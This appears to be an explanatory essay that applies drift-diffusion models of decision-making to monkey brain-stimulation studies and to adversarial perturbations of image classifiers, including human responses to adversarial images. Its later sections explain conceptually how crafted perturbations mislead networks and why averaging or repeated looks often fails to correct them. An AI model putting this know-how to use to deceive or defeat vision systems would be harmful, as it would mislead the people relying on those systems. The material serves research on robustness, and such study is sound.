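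The experiments cannot show whether slowing people down reduces their bias, because Dekel and Sagi measured reaction times but did not control them. They warn that comparing fast and slow trials is not the same as making people slower by moving the decision boundaries apart. If evidence accumulation has a head start toward one boundary, the slow trials are mostly those on which noise happened to cancel it, so their lack of bias comes partly from sorting the trials by speed.

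### Injecting a bias into the evidence

Researchers can choose where a bias enters by stimulating the brain, whereas with an illusion they have to infer this from behaviour. In the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to the same direction of motion, so a weak current through a fine electrode excites a cluster tuned to, for example, rightward motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments in which monkeys watched the moving dots for one or two seconds, with current flowing throughout the display on half the trials. The current shifted the monkeys' judgments towards the direction to which the stimulated neurons were tuned, so a second or more of viewing did not cancel a bias that was present the whole time.

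Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let two monkeys answer whenever they were ready. Stimulation shifted choices at 15 of 20 sites, and they analysed those 15. The shift was as large as adding 14% coherent motion would have produced in one monkey, and 28% in the other. Choices in the stimulated neurons' preferred direction became 37 to 39 milliseconds faster, and choices in the opposite direction 44 to 58 milliseconds slower.

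Decisions slowed when the monkey chose against the direction the current favored. Ditterich and colleagues concluded from this that the current adds to the evidence on every trial, and that the brain weighs it against the dots. If stimulation had taken over the decision on some trials and done nothing on the rest, it would not have slowed these choices. A more recent experiment in *Linking neural population formatting to function* supports their conclusion. When monkeys could report intermediate directions, MT stimulation moved their answers to a point between the true motion and the direction the neurons preferred.

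A head start would also speed up one choice and slow down the other, so response times alone do not identify a constant push. The two differ in how much they change timing relative to choices. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated area LIP, where activity resembles the running total, at 24 sites in two monkeys. In one monkey, the current shifted choices as much as a 2.1% change in motion coherence would, but it changed response times as much as a 4.3% or 7.7% change would, depending on the direction chosen, so no single change in the motion could have had both effects. When the researchers compared LIP and MT sites with similar effects on timing, MT stimulation shifted choices about seven times as much as LIP stimulation did.

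The drift-diffusion model fit the LIP results best with a head start of 16.9% of the distance to the boundary in this monkey and 4.7% in the other, with no detectable change in drift. It fit the MT results from the first monkey best with a change in drift equal to 9.3% coherence and no detectable head start.

In both areas the current stayed on until the monkey responded, so its duration cannot explain the difference. In MT the extra activity is added to every new piece of evidence, so its effect accumulates, while in LIP it raises the total by a fixed amount. To check this, Hanks and colleagues estimated that the current added about 5 spikes per second to the neurons' firing, and that LIP firing rises by about 27 spikes per second over the course of a decision. The added activity is equivalent to 18.5% of that rise, close to the fitted head start, although they caution that the numbers are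 approximate.

A persistent disturbance can therefore be either kind of bias. If it enters before the evidence is summed, it acts as a constant push that more time does not dilute. If it enters afterwards, it acts as a head start.

Whether the brain keeps the total in LIP is less certain. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, temporarily silenced LIP and found that monkeys judged the dots as well as before, while silencing MT badly impaired their judgments. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* offers one way to reconcile this with the stimulation results: silencing LIP does disturb decisions, but the brain makes up for the loss.

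### Confidence follows the injected evidence

A decision-maker who could tell that something was wrong with the evidence might at least be less sure of the answer. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, tested this by sometimes offering two monkeys a third option after the dots had gone, a smaller but certain reward. A monkey that takes this option shows little confidence in its judgment. The researchers stimulated 63 sites in MT and a neighbouring motion area.

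The monkeys took the safe option less often when the current and the dots favored the same direction and more often when they favored opposite directions, as if the motion itself had changed. Overall, they did not take it more often when the current was on. They were least confident when the current and the dots roughly cancelled out. At sites where the current shifted choices more, it also shifted confidence more, with a correlation of 0.87.

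The safe option could reveal a loss of confidence, because the monkeys chose it more often when the current was ten times stronger. A current that strong excites neurons with many different preferences and so makes the evidence less clear. At the usual strength, the monkeys learned a slight bias against the stimulated direction, but they applied it on all trials, which caused errors when the current was off. In the model's terms, they behaved like a decider who does not know which trials contain shifted evidence and calculates confidence from the total as usual.

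### Suppressed neurons lose their influence

Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) did the opposite experiment in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*. They used a virus to give MT neurons a light-sensitive pump, so that red light reduced the firing of a small cluster. This should bias choices against the direction that the cluster prefers. The light turned on and off with the dots, which were shown for a random duration of about 0.1 to 0.9 seconds.

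On short trials the monkeys' choices shifted as expected, by the equivalent of 4.7% coherence. On trials longer than about 350 milliseconds, the shift was 0.6%, too small to distinguish from zero. Confidence followed the same pattern. These figures come from the first 500 trials of each session and exclude trials on which the light had little effect on the neurons.

A drift shift should have kept affecting choices on long trials, because the light suppressed the neurons just as much on those trials as on short ones. Even if the monkeys decided early and ignored later evidence, the effect should not have faded, because the early evidence was equally distorted on both kinds of trial.

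The bias also faded during a session. Across the ten longest sessions, it fell from 3.5% coherence in the first 500 trials to 0.7% afterwards, although the light suppressed the neurons at least as strongly as before. The monkeys had little reason to learn to correct the bias from their rewards, because they earned about 4% more reward on trials with the light on.

Fetsch and colleagues suggest that later stages of processing detect that the silenced cluster is unreliable and use other neurons instead. They call this speculative, and the statistical evidence that longer trials reduced the bias is strong for confidence but marginal for choices. If they are right, the extra time helped because the brain changed which evidence it used, since averaging more of the same evidence would not have reduced the bias.

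The brain may work around missing evidence more easily than false evidence. In data from one of the same monkeys, the bias from electrical stimulation did not fade during a session. Newsome and colleagues found that destroying a small part of MT made a monkey three to eight times worse at detecting coherent motion, but with daily practice the animal recovered within a week. Fetsch and colleagues point out, however, that their comparison is between suppression with light and stimulation with electricity, so either difference could explain why only the bias from suppression faded.

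### Misleading evidence that comes early

In some tasks, slow responses are more accurate because the misleading evidence is short-lived. In the flanker task, people see a row of arrows and report which way the middle one points. When the surrounding arrows point the other way, people make many more mistakes, mostly when they respond quickly. In 1988 Gratton, Coles and colleagues sorted responses by speed and found that, on such displays, fairly fast responses were right less than half the time, while slow responses were almost always right.

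The usual explanation is that attention starts spread over the whole row of arrows and then narrows to the middle one. White, Ratcliff and Starns built this into a diffusion model in 2011, in which the drift first favours the wrong answer, then reverses as attention narrows. In the Simon task, where an object's position prompts a response with the wrong hand, models include a brief impulse towards the wrong response that fades by itself.

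As a simple version, suppose that the drift is −2 for the first 0.2 units of time and +1 from then on, with s = 1. At 0.2 the average total is −0.4. It then climbs by one per unit of time, so it crosses zero at 0.6 and equals t − 0.6 from 0.2 onwards. For an answer at a fixed time t, accuracy is

P(correct) = Φ( (t − 0.6) / √t )

| Time of answer | Accuracy with the misleading start | Accuracy with a drift of +1 throughout |
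|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 78% |
| 1 | 66% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 4 | 96% | 98% |

The misleading evidence in the first 0.2 units is equivalent to a head start of 0.6 for the wrong side. It does lasting harm only if the decider commits too early. With a boundary at 1, about 14% of decisions reach the wrong side before the drift changes direction. With a boundary at 2, only about 0.03% do, and overall accuracy is 94%. With a boundary at 4, overall accuracy is 99.9%.

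Here a more cautious decider does better, even though the early push is twice as strong as the signal that follows. This depends on the drift changing direction. In the flanker task, the surrounding arrows stay on the screen but lose their influence because the viewer knows that only the middle arrow counts and can learn to ignore the others. If the middle arrow itself is misleading, narrowing attention onto it does not help.

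### Whether extra time brings in more evidence

All these calculations assume that a decider with more time keeps collecting evidence. In 2008 Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen showed that monkeys often do not. The experimenters controlled how long the dots stayed on, so the monkeys gained nothing by deciding early. A brief change in the motion still influenced their choices much more when it came early than when it came late, and activity in LIP suggested that the total evidence had often reached a boundary well before the dots disappeared. Fetsch and colleagues also found that accuracy levelled off at longer viewing times, which they took as a sign of early commitment.

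People therefore don't always deliberate longer when they look longer. If someone has already settled on an answer because of misleading early evidence, leaving the picture on the screen may change nothing. In experiments that vary only the viewing time, an error that persists after a long look could come from a constant bias or from a decision that ended early.

The source of the noise also matters. The diffusion equation has one noise term, which might represent flicker in the picture, unreliable neurons or mistakes in adding up. In 2016 Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues separated some of these sources in a task where people saw a series of tilted patterns and judged which of two overlapping categories they came from. Most of the avoidable errors arose in combining the patterns, rather than in perceiving each one or from random slips in choosing a response. About two thirds of the errors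 in combining came from random imprecision, and the rest from systematic departures from the best way to weigh the evidence.

This makes the case for thinking again somewhat stronger. If noise in the picture caused an error, going over the same remembered picture cannot remove it, because the noise is the same each time. If the error arose in the mental arithmetic, a second attempt at the same evidence may come out differently, and averaging several attempts would help. Averaging would not correct the systematic third, which would recur on every attempt.

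The diffusion model also has trouble accounting for the speed-accuracy tradeoff. In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) had 20 people each judge 5,000 tilted patches at five levels of contrast and under five degrees of time pressure. In the standard account, time pressure should change only the boundary, and contrast only the drift.

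The researchers excluded five people who could not respond quickly enough in the fastest condition, though including them gave very similar results. Among the rest, errors were 13 milliseconds faster than correct answers under the most extreme time pressure, 38 milliseconds faster when the pressure eased a little, and 51 milliseconds slower when there was none. The spread of response times relative to their average and the skew of their distribution also showed this U-shaped pattern. The standard account could not reproduce any of these three patterns. When the researchers let every parameter vary with time pressure, all the parameters changed, and the fit was still imperfect.

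Such failures weaken the prediction that caution strengthens a constant push, because that prediction assumes that a careful person changes only the boundary, by raising it. Several other groups have fitted lower drift rates to people who were hurrying. If slowing down also improves the evidence people take in at each moment, v rises along with the boundary, and a push that outweighs the signal in a hurried decision might not outweigh it in a careful one.

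The MT experiments do not test whether biases fade when decisions are slower, because the monkeys either set their own pace or watched for a time that the experimenters chose. A direct test would stimulate MT while varying how long the monkeys must wait for their reward, which is how Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen changed their animals' caution in 2014. If only the decision boundary rises, the current should shift more choices when the monkeys decide slowly than when they decide quickly.

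## Is an adversarial perturbation more like noise or more like bias?

Electrical stimulation of MT biased the monkeys because it added evidence for one direction at every moment of viewing. An adversarial perturbation can bias an image classifier in much the same way, even though it often looks like faint static to people. A very simple classifier shows how this can happen.

### A chosen direction and a random one

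A linear classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list of pixel values, w the list of weights and c a constant, the score is w·x + c. Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Adding a perturbation δ to the picture changes the score by

w·δ = |w| |δ| cos θ

where |w| and |δ| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows, and θ is the angle between them. An attacker who knows the weights can point δ directly against w and lower the score by the full |w||δ|.

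A random perturbation of the same length changes the score far less. In a picture with d pixels, its squared length is the sum of its squared components along d perpendicular directions, so each squared component averages 1/d of the total. The component along w is therefore typically about 1/√d of the perturbation's length, and the score moves by about |w||δ|/√d. With d = 10,000, the aligned perturbation changes the score about 100 times as much.

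For example, a model might score a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 255, by a weight of +1 or −1 and adding up the results. If an attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every other pixel, each by one level, the score falls by 1 per pixel, or 10,000 in total. If coin flips decide whether to darken or brighten each pixel, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 100. To match the attacker, the random changes would have to be about 100 levels per pixel, which would ruin the picture.

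*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes that adversarial examples exist because many pixel changes, each too small to notice, add up to one large change in the output. The drift-diffusion model adds up small contributions in the same way, but over moments instead of pixels. Turning a perturbation upside down keeps its size but disrupts its alignment, so it is a useful control in experiments on people.

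### From linear classifiers to deep networks

A deep network passes the picture through many layers, so its score is not a simple weighted sum. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) that the √d ratio still roughly holds if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to the picture. To test this on real networks, they picked m directions at random and searched for the shortest perturbation that combined only those directions. If the boundary were flat, this perturbation should be √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one in any direction. In four networks, the average length was 0 to 10% above that prediction, even when m was only 1% of d.

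An attacker who can use only a random 1% of the directions therefore needs a perturbation just ten times as long, which may still be hard to see. Purely random noise is much weaker. For the ImageNet photographs in these tests, √d is about 400, and noise strong enough to change the label is plainly visible. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi et al., 2018) also reports that the linear theory predicted how much random noise deep networks tolerate.

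A network can have a nearly flat decision boundary without behaving linearly between the input and that boundary. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the output changes slope more often along an adversarial direction than along a random one, which contradicts an assumption in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. The linear calculation is therefore a good guide to the relative size of chosen and random perturbations, but it poorly describes what the network computes between the input and the boundary.

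### Looking at the same picture again

Many networks are deterministic, so one that mislabels a picture once will mislabel it on every pass, whether or not anyone has tampered with the picture. In the formula for correlated samples, ρ equals 1, so a hundred passes provide no more evidence than one. Repetition can help only if something changes between passes.

People's eyes constantly make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades, of roughly 2 to 100 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). The centre of the visual field can resolve about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest jump moves the image by at least one "pixel", as *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) points out. The paper hypothesises that this makes human vision more robust.

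The nervous system also adds its own noise, which psychologists measure by showing people the same stimuli twice. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, the second 25 trials of each block repeated the first 25 in a new order. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* argues that if someone answers differently the second time, the difference must come from inside the observer. An adversarial perturbation is part of the stimulus, so it is present both times.

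Engineers can make a network's passes differ by adding noise to the picture, or by dropout, which switches off a random selection of its units each time. A language model usually picks each next word at random, weighted by probability, so two attempts at the same question can follow different reasoning. Its answers may vary even with this randomness turned off. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that traces most of this variation to changes in how many requests a server processes together, which depends on how busy it is. Such differences add no new information about the question.

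Changing the view does not guarantee a better answer either. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) found that a perturbation had less effect when the network was applied to a different region of the picture. But *Saccader* (2019) tested networks that classify a picture from a series of glimpses and found no meaningful robustness from the glimpses alone. It also notes that the earlier work used perturbations designed for one crop of the picture. An attacker who knows that the view will vary can design a perturbation that works on average across the views.

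### Perturbations that carry real evidence for the wrong class

A perturbation might persist across views because it contains patterns that do correlate with the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any number f(x) computed from a picture x. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst small change to every picture. Training only for accuracy does not favour robust features, so networks also learn useful ones that a small change can reverse.

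To test this, the researchers took each training picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and chose a new category for it. They perturbed the picture until an ordinary network assigned it to that category, then stored it under the new label. A picture labelled "cat", for instance, might still look like a dog. They then trained a fresh network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal ones.

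With new categories chosen at random, the fresh network labelled 63.3% of the normal test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% by guessing. Some of this accuracy could come from visible features that leaked into the perturbations. In a second version, all the pictures in each category shared one wrong label, so a network that relied on visible features would fail the normal test. The fresh network still got 43.7% right, which makes leakage a much less likely explanation. The perturbations must have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

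If this account is right, a perturbation shifts the drift. Every look that preserves the fine pattern contains the same evidence for the wrong class, so averaging more looks does not remove it. Asking a second network may not help, because separately trained networks tend to learn similar features. A change to the image that destroys the fine pattern but leaves the visible shapes could help, because it removes the false evidence.

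### Perturbations as nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from how often a classifier fails when someone adds random noise to a picture. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value and μ the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

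distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original. If just 1% of such copies fool the classifier, the nearest error is only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. Pushing it out to 0.5 would require an error rate of about 3 in 10 million.

Several deep networks came close to this relationship, so Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer to the original inputs than one would expect from the networks' errors under noise. One network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits was an exception, because it had become more robust to small perturbations without improving under noise.

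Adversarial errors also differ from ordinary errors on clean pictures. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial task with a known true boundary between classes. Ordinary errors clustered near that boundary, on pictures that people also find hard, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Adding random noise during training removed about 90% of the adversarial errors, which fits the proposed link with noise.

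Averaging over noisy copies of a picture does not protect a linear classifier from an attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that, for such a classifier, a majority vote over noisy copies gives the same answer as a single look without noise. In the example above, suppose an attacker moves the picture 0.30 towards the boundary, which puts it 0.07 on the wrong side. About 75% of noisy copies are then also on the wrong side, and a vote among 25 of them is wrong 99.7% of the time.

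The vote could succeed if the errors formed a small pocket instead of filling everything beyond a flat boundary. Most noisy copies of a picture inside the pocket would then land outside it, where the classifier is right. So whether the vote helps depends on the shape of the error region the attacker has found.

### Evidence for both kinds

Some adversarial perturbations seem to act like noise and others like bias. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary adversarial pictures with "adversarial bugs", which they designed to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. They then randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the pictures.

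| After random changes | Keeps the attacker's label | Returns to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial pictures | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial bugs | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The bugs also contained little that a network could learn from. When the researchers repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment with them, accuracy on normal pictures was close to guessing, at 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed relabelling. With ordinary perturbations, accuracy was 62.0% and 33.4%.

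Averaging over varied views should therefore correct most bugs but very few ordinary adversarial pictures. Real attacks produce a mixture of the two, in proportions that depend on the attack's strength. When the attacker could change each colour value by at most 3 levels out of 255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network behaved like bugs, with little effect on other copies of the network. That share fell to 14.5% at 5 levels and 0.2% at 8. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum. The network had also been trained on the same kinds of random changes, so it had already learned to recognise real features despite them.

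Networks appear to store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. Different features therefore share units and interfere with one another, which may help explain why networks are so easy to attack. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features whose interference adds up on one target. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. The evidence from a real image classifier is indirect. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

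*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this idea to Ilyas and colleagues' features. In artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, networks trained to resist attacks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. But the weak features were thirty times smaller by design, so the result may not carry over to photographs. Either way, the interference comes from the network's fixed weights, so repeating the same computation does not remove it.

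Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the number of dimensions in which pictures can vary while a network still assigns them to one class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Almost any picture is therefore close to one that the network would classify as a cat with high confidence. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes resisted attacks better, though this correlation doesn't show that lower dimensionality caused the resistance.

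### Four targets for an attacker

The perturbations described so far mostly change the average evidence. An attacker can also target its variability, the initial expectation, or the rule or goal the decider uses to judge the evidence. The table gives an example of each, with the accuracy that the drift-diffusion model predicts at three boundaries. Without an attack, v = 1 and s = 1, and accuracy is 88%, 98% and 99.97%.

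| Target | Example | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average evidence (b = 1.5) | A faint pattern adds evidence for "dog" to every look at a cat | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| Variability (s = 2) | Extra flicker makes moving dots jumpier without changing their average direction | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| Initial expectation (z = −0.5) | Someone falsely tells the viewer in advance that most displays move left | 64% | 95% | 99.9% |
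| Rule or goal (drift of −1) | Someone changes "Which side has more dots?" to "Which side has fewer?" | 12% | 2% | 0.03% |

More time overcomes added variability, but the decider may not realise that it needs more time. At a = 1, doubling s cuts the average decision time from 0.76 to 0.24, and a decider who doesn't notice the change still feels 88% sure. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, people and monkeys watched moving dots, and more variable motion made their decisions faster and more confident. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, however, reports slower responses to more variable evidence in a different task, and in a fitted model, a change in drift accounted for the slowing. An attack that adds variability can therefore also weaken the average evidence that reaches the decision.

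Changing the rule or goal leaves the evidence intact. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, people compared two groups of dots. A larger total number of dots made them more confident when picking the group with more dots and less confident when picking the group with fewer. Someone who has the wrong question in mind will answer that question more reliably by counting more carefully, but can correct the mistake only by going back to the question they were asked.

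## What happens when people look longer at adversarial images?

People can usually recognise a picture that fools a network if they can look for as long as they like. When the picture appears for less than a tenth of a second, some perturbations do cause people to make mistakes. The evidence that a longer look corrects these mistakes is weaker than it first appears, partly because few experiments have varied viewing time.

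### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people. In each session, participants chose between two answers (cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage). Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, lasting 20 milliseconds each. The short exposure and the masks were meant to limit feedback from later to earlier stages of vision, because the networks under attack had no such feedback.

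An attacker can calculate which pixel changes would mislead a network but cannot do this for a person. The researchers therefore designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, hoping these would also affect people. They put an artificial retina in front of the networks to blur each picture more towards its edges, as the eye does. Each colour value could change by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is enough to see. The perturbations reduced the accuracy of two other networks, which were not used in the design, from at least 96% to between 6% and 17%.

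As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down, to break its alignment, before adding it to the same photograph. The two further networks still got 85% to 95% of these pictures right. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones, a standardised effect of 0.66 (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*). Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the upright version.

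The flipped control doesn't rule out the possibility that an upright perturbation simply hides details people need, since it follows the edges of the picture. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues added trials on which neither answer was right. For example, people saw an aeroplane with a perturbation designed to make networks answer "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only hid details, people would have no reason to prefer the attacker's target, but they chose it more than half the time in all three pairs of categories.

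Response times also fit the idea that the perturbation adds evidence. On ordinary trials, people tended to take longer over adversarial pictures, as they would if false evidence opposed the true evidence. On trials with no right answer, they responded fastest for the category pair with the strongest bias. But only two of the comparisons on ordinary trials were statistically significant, and the second pattern comes from only three category pairs.

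### Fast and slow answers to the same glimpse

Elsayed and colleagues divided the trials with no right answer into thirds by response time. The bias towards the target was significant in the fast responses but not in the slow ones. Dekel and Sagi found that biases from expectations and tilt illusions also declined in slower responses. The simplest explanation for their results was that evidence accumulation started closer to the favoured answer.

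Other explanations also work for an adversarial picture. A picture of an aeroplane provides no evidence for "cat" over "dog", so v = 0. The table gives the share of choices for the target when s = 1 and the boundary is at 1. The bias in each row is just strong enough to make the overall share 65%.

| Source of the bias | Fastest third | Middle third | Slowest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head start of 0.3 | 86% | 59% | 51% |
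| Constant push of 0.31 on every picture | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Constant push of 2 on 31% of pictures, none on the rest | 74% | 66% | 55% |

A push can therefore produce a decline if its strength varies between pictures. People choose the target quickly when the perturbation works well, so the slow third consists mostly of pictures on which it did little. Elsayed and colleagues favour a similar explanation, suggesting that people answered faster, and perhaps more confidently, when the perturbation affected them more.

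The masks further complicate the comparison because everyone saw the picture for the same time, so slow responses used no more input than fast ones. Suppose the perturbation pushed the total only while the picture was visible, and noise alone then carried the total to a boundary. A push of 3 lasting 0.1 units of time would act like the head start in the first row. A perturbation that adds false evidence at every moment of viewing could then produce a bias that fades in slow responses. If people instead kept sampling from a memory of the picture, the push would continue. Either way, we can learn little from splitting responses by speed about what another second of looking would do.

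It is also unclear whether the bias declined, because the published tests compare each third with 50% and not with the other thirds. If people chose the target on 60% of fast trials and 55% of slow ones, each with a standard error of 3 points, the first figure would differ significantly from 50% (p = 0.001) and the second would not (p = 0.10), but the two figures would not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.24). In the slides for a talk of the same title, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) printed p-values of 0.05, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31 on the plot of the nine thirds. Such values are consistent with either a smaller bias in those thirds or none.

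### How much survives a long look

The claim that unlimited viewing removes the effect rests mainly on the researchers' own inspection of the pictures and on a small survey. In the laboratory, four of the six people who glimpsed one picture of a spider called it a snake. None of the 13 people who later answered an emailed survey about the picture called it a snake.

That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (exact test, p = 0.004), but the researchers had chosen this picture because it fooled people. The email survey also had no masks and no deadline of about two seconds, so viewing time was not the only thing that changed. The result for one spider picture doesn't show how people would respond to the others.

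Veerabadran and colleagues ran a better test, in which 50 people judged cats and dogs online with no time limit. They misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial pictures, compared with 8.9% in the control condition. This gap of 4.6 points is within the 4 to 9 points found with brief exposures, so longer viewing did not clearly shrink the effect. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different people and screens, and the range for brief exposures averages over all three pairs of categories.

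Veerabadran and colleagues take the result as a sign that large perturbations may work partly by hiding useful details. In the model, hiding details lowers v rather than adding evidence for the wrong answer. More time can compensate for a weaker signal if some signal remains, but it cannot recover details that the perturbation has erased.

### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

The same team then tested whether much smaller perturbations, limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, influence people. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions stayed on the screen, with no masks, until the person answered. The team ran three experiments, each with a different kind of pair and nearly 400 participants.

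| Two versions of the same photograph | Preference above 50% for the version the networks favoured (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| One perturbed to look more like its true class, one less like it | 3 to 5 points |
| One perturbed towards a new class, one with the same perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| One perturbed towards one new class, one towards another | 5 to 7 points |

Each design has a weakness that another avoids. In the first, a perturbation might make a cat look more catlike just by sharpening the picture. In the second, people might choose whichever version looks more distorted, although a control experiment suggested that they did not. The third rules out any fixed preference for one version, because people's choices between the same two pictures depended on which class they were asked about. Its weakness is that it requires asking people an odd question, such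 as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

The preference grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was detectable even at 2 levels. At that size, people in the third experiment chose the networks' favoured version 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to design the perturbations.

In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and still saw the original object clearly. In a separate test, people made few errors when classifying single pictures with perturbations of up to 16 levels.

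People can recognize a picture correctly and still show a bias when choosing between two versions of it, because the two tasks use the evidence differently. In the choice, both pictures show the same omelette, so the evidence for an omelette cancels and the answer depends on noise and the small difference between the pictures. A 52% preference corresponds to a shift of just 0.05 standard deviations of the noise, since Φ(0.05) = 0.52. When someone names a single picture, the evidence for an omelette does not cancel. If that evidence amounts to 3 standard deviations, recognition is 99.87% accurate, and a shift of 0.05 away from "omelette" lowers accuracy only to 99.84%.

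These experiments show that some bias can persist when people are not rushed. Because people chose how long to look, the results do not show whether the bias grows or shrinks with viewing time. Some people may also have answered without looking carefully, which would pull the average towards 50% and hide part of the effect.

The structure of a perturbation mattered as well as its size. In another experiment, people preferred perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly, to those from convolutional networks, which first combine information within small neighbourhoods. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the difference in edges (0.16). People may therefore respond to faint shapes that they could in principle see, not only to patterns that affect only networks.

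### What agreement with a network shows

Researchers dispute whether such agreement means that people and networks see alike. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects. With no limit on viewing time, people guessed which of two labels the network had given. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. When the choice was among 48 labels, 88% of people still did better than chance.

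Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that counting the people who beat chance exaggerates how often people agree with the network. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a person needs only two matches to beat chance under Zhou and Firestone's scoring, so about 45% of people guessing at random would do so. In the reanalysis, people matched the network on about 10% of pictures, compared with 2% by guessing, and no one matched it on as many as half.

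How often people agreed with the network also depended on the other labels offered. One pattern that a network called a volcano contained a glowing orange curve, which suits "volcano" well if the other labels are random. Dujmović and colleagues also tested alternatives that shared this feature, such as "lighter" and "table lamp". Across ten patterns, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers also made patterns resembling television static that two networks classified confidently. People agreed with the networks' labels for these only at chance level, and no single pattern was reliably above chance.

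Both papers can be right about their own measurements, because people's agreement with the network can be reliable but weak. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a network must output a label, which can't capture that difference. Someone who looks at an adversarial image for longer may notice more of the resemblance without being at risk of mistaking the image for the object. In the experiment with static-like patterns, people's agreement with the network rose with practice.

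Some perturbations have no measurable effect on people's answers. *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports a brain-imaging experiment in which people classified clean pictures, pictures with two kinds of adversarial perturbation, and pictures with random noise. Accuracy ranged from 96.6% to 99.2%, with no significant differences in accuracy or response time. The paper proposes that a later stage of human vision may correct the perturbation. But because nearly every answer was right, accuracy can't show whether the perturbation was corrected or was too small to need correcting.

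### Perturbations from robust networks

Adversarial images affect people much more strongly when they are made to fool a network that has undergone adversarial training, also called robustification. This means training the network on perturbed pictures with their correct labels, which forces it to rely on robust features. Fooling the network then requires changes that affect those features, and people may rely on them too.

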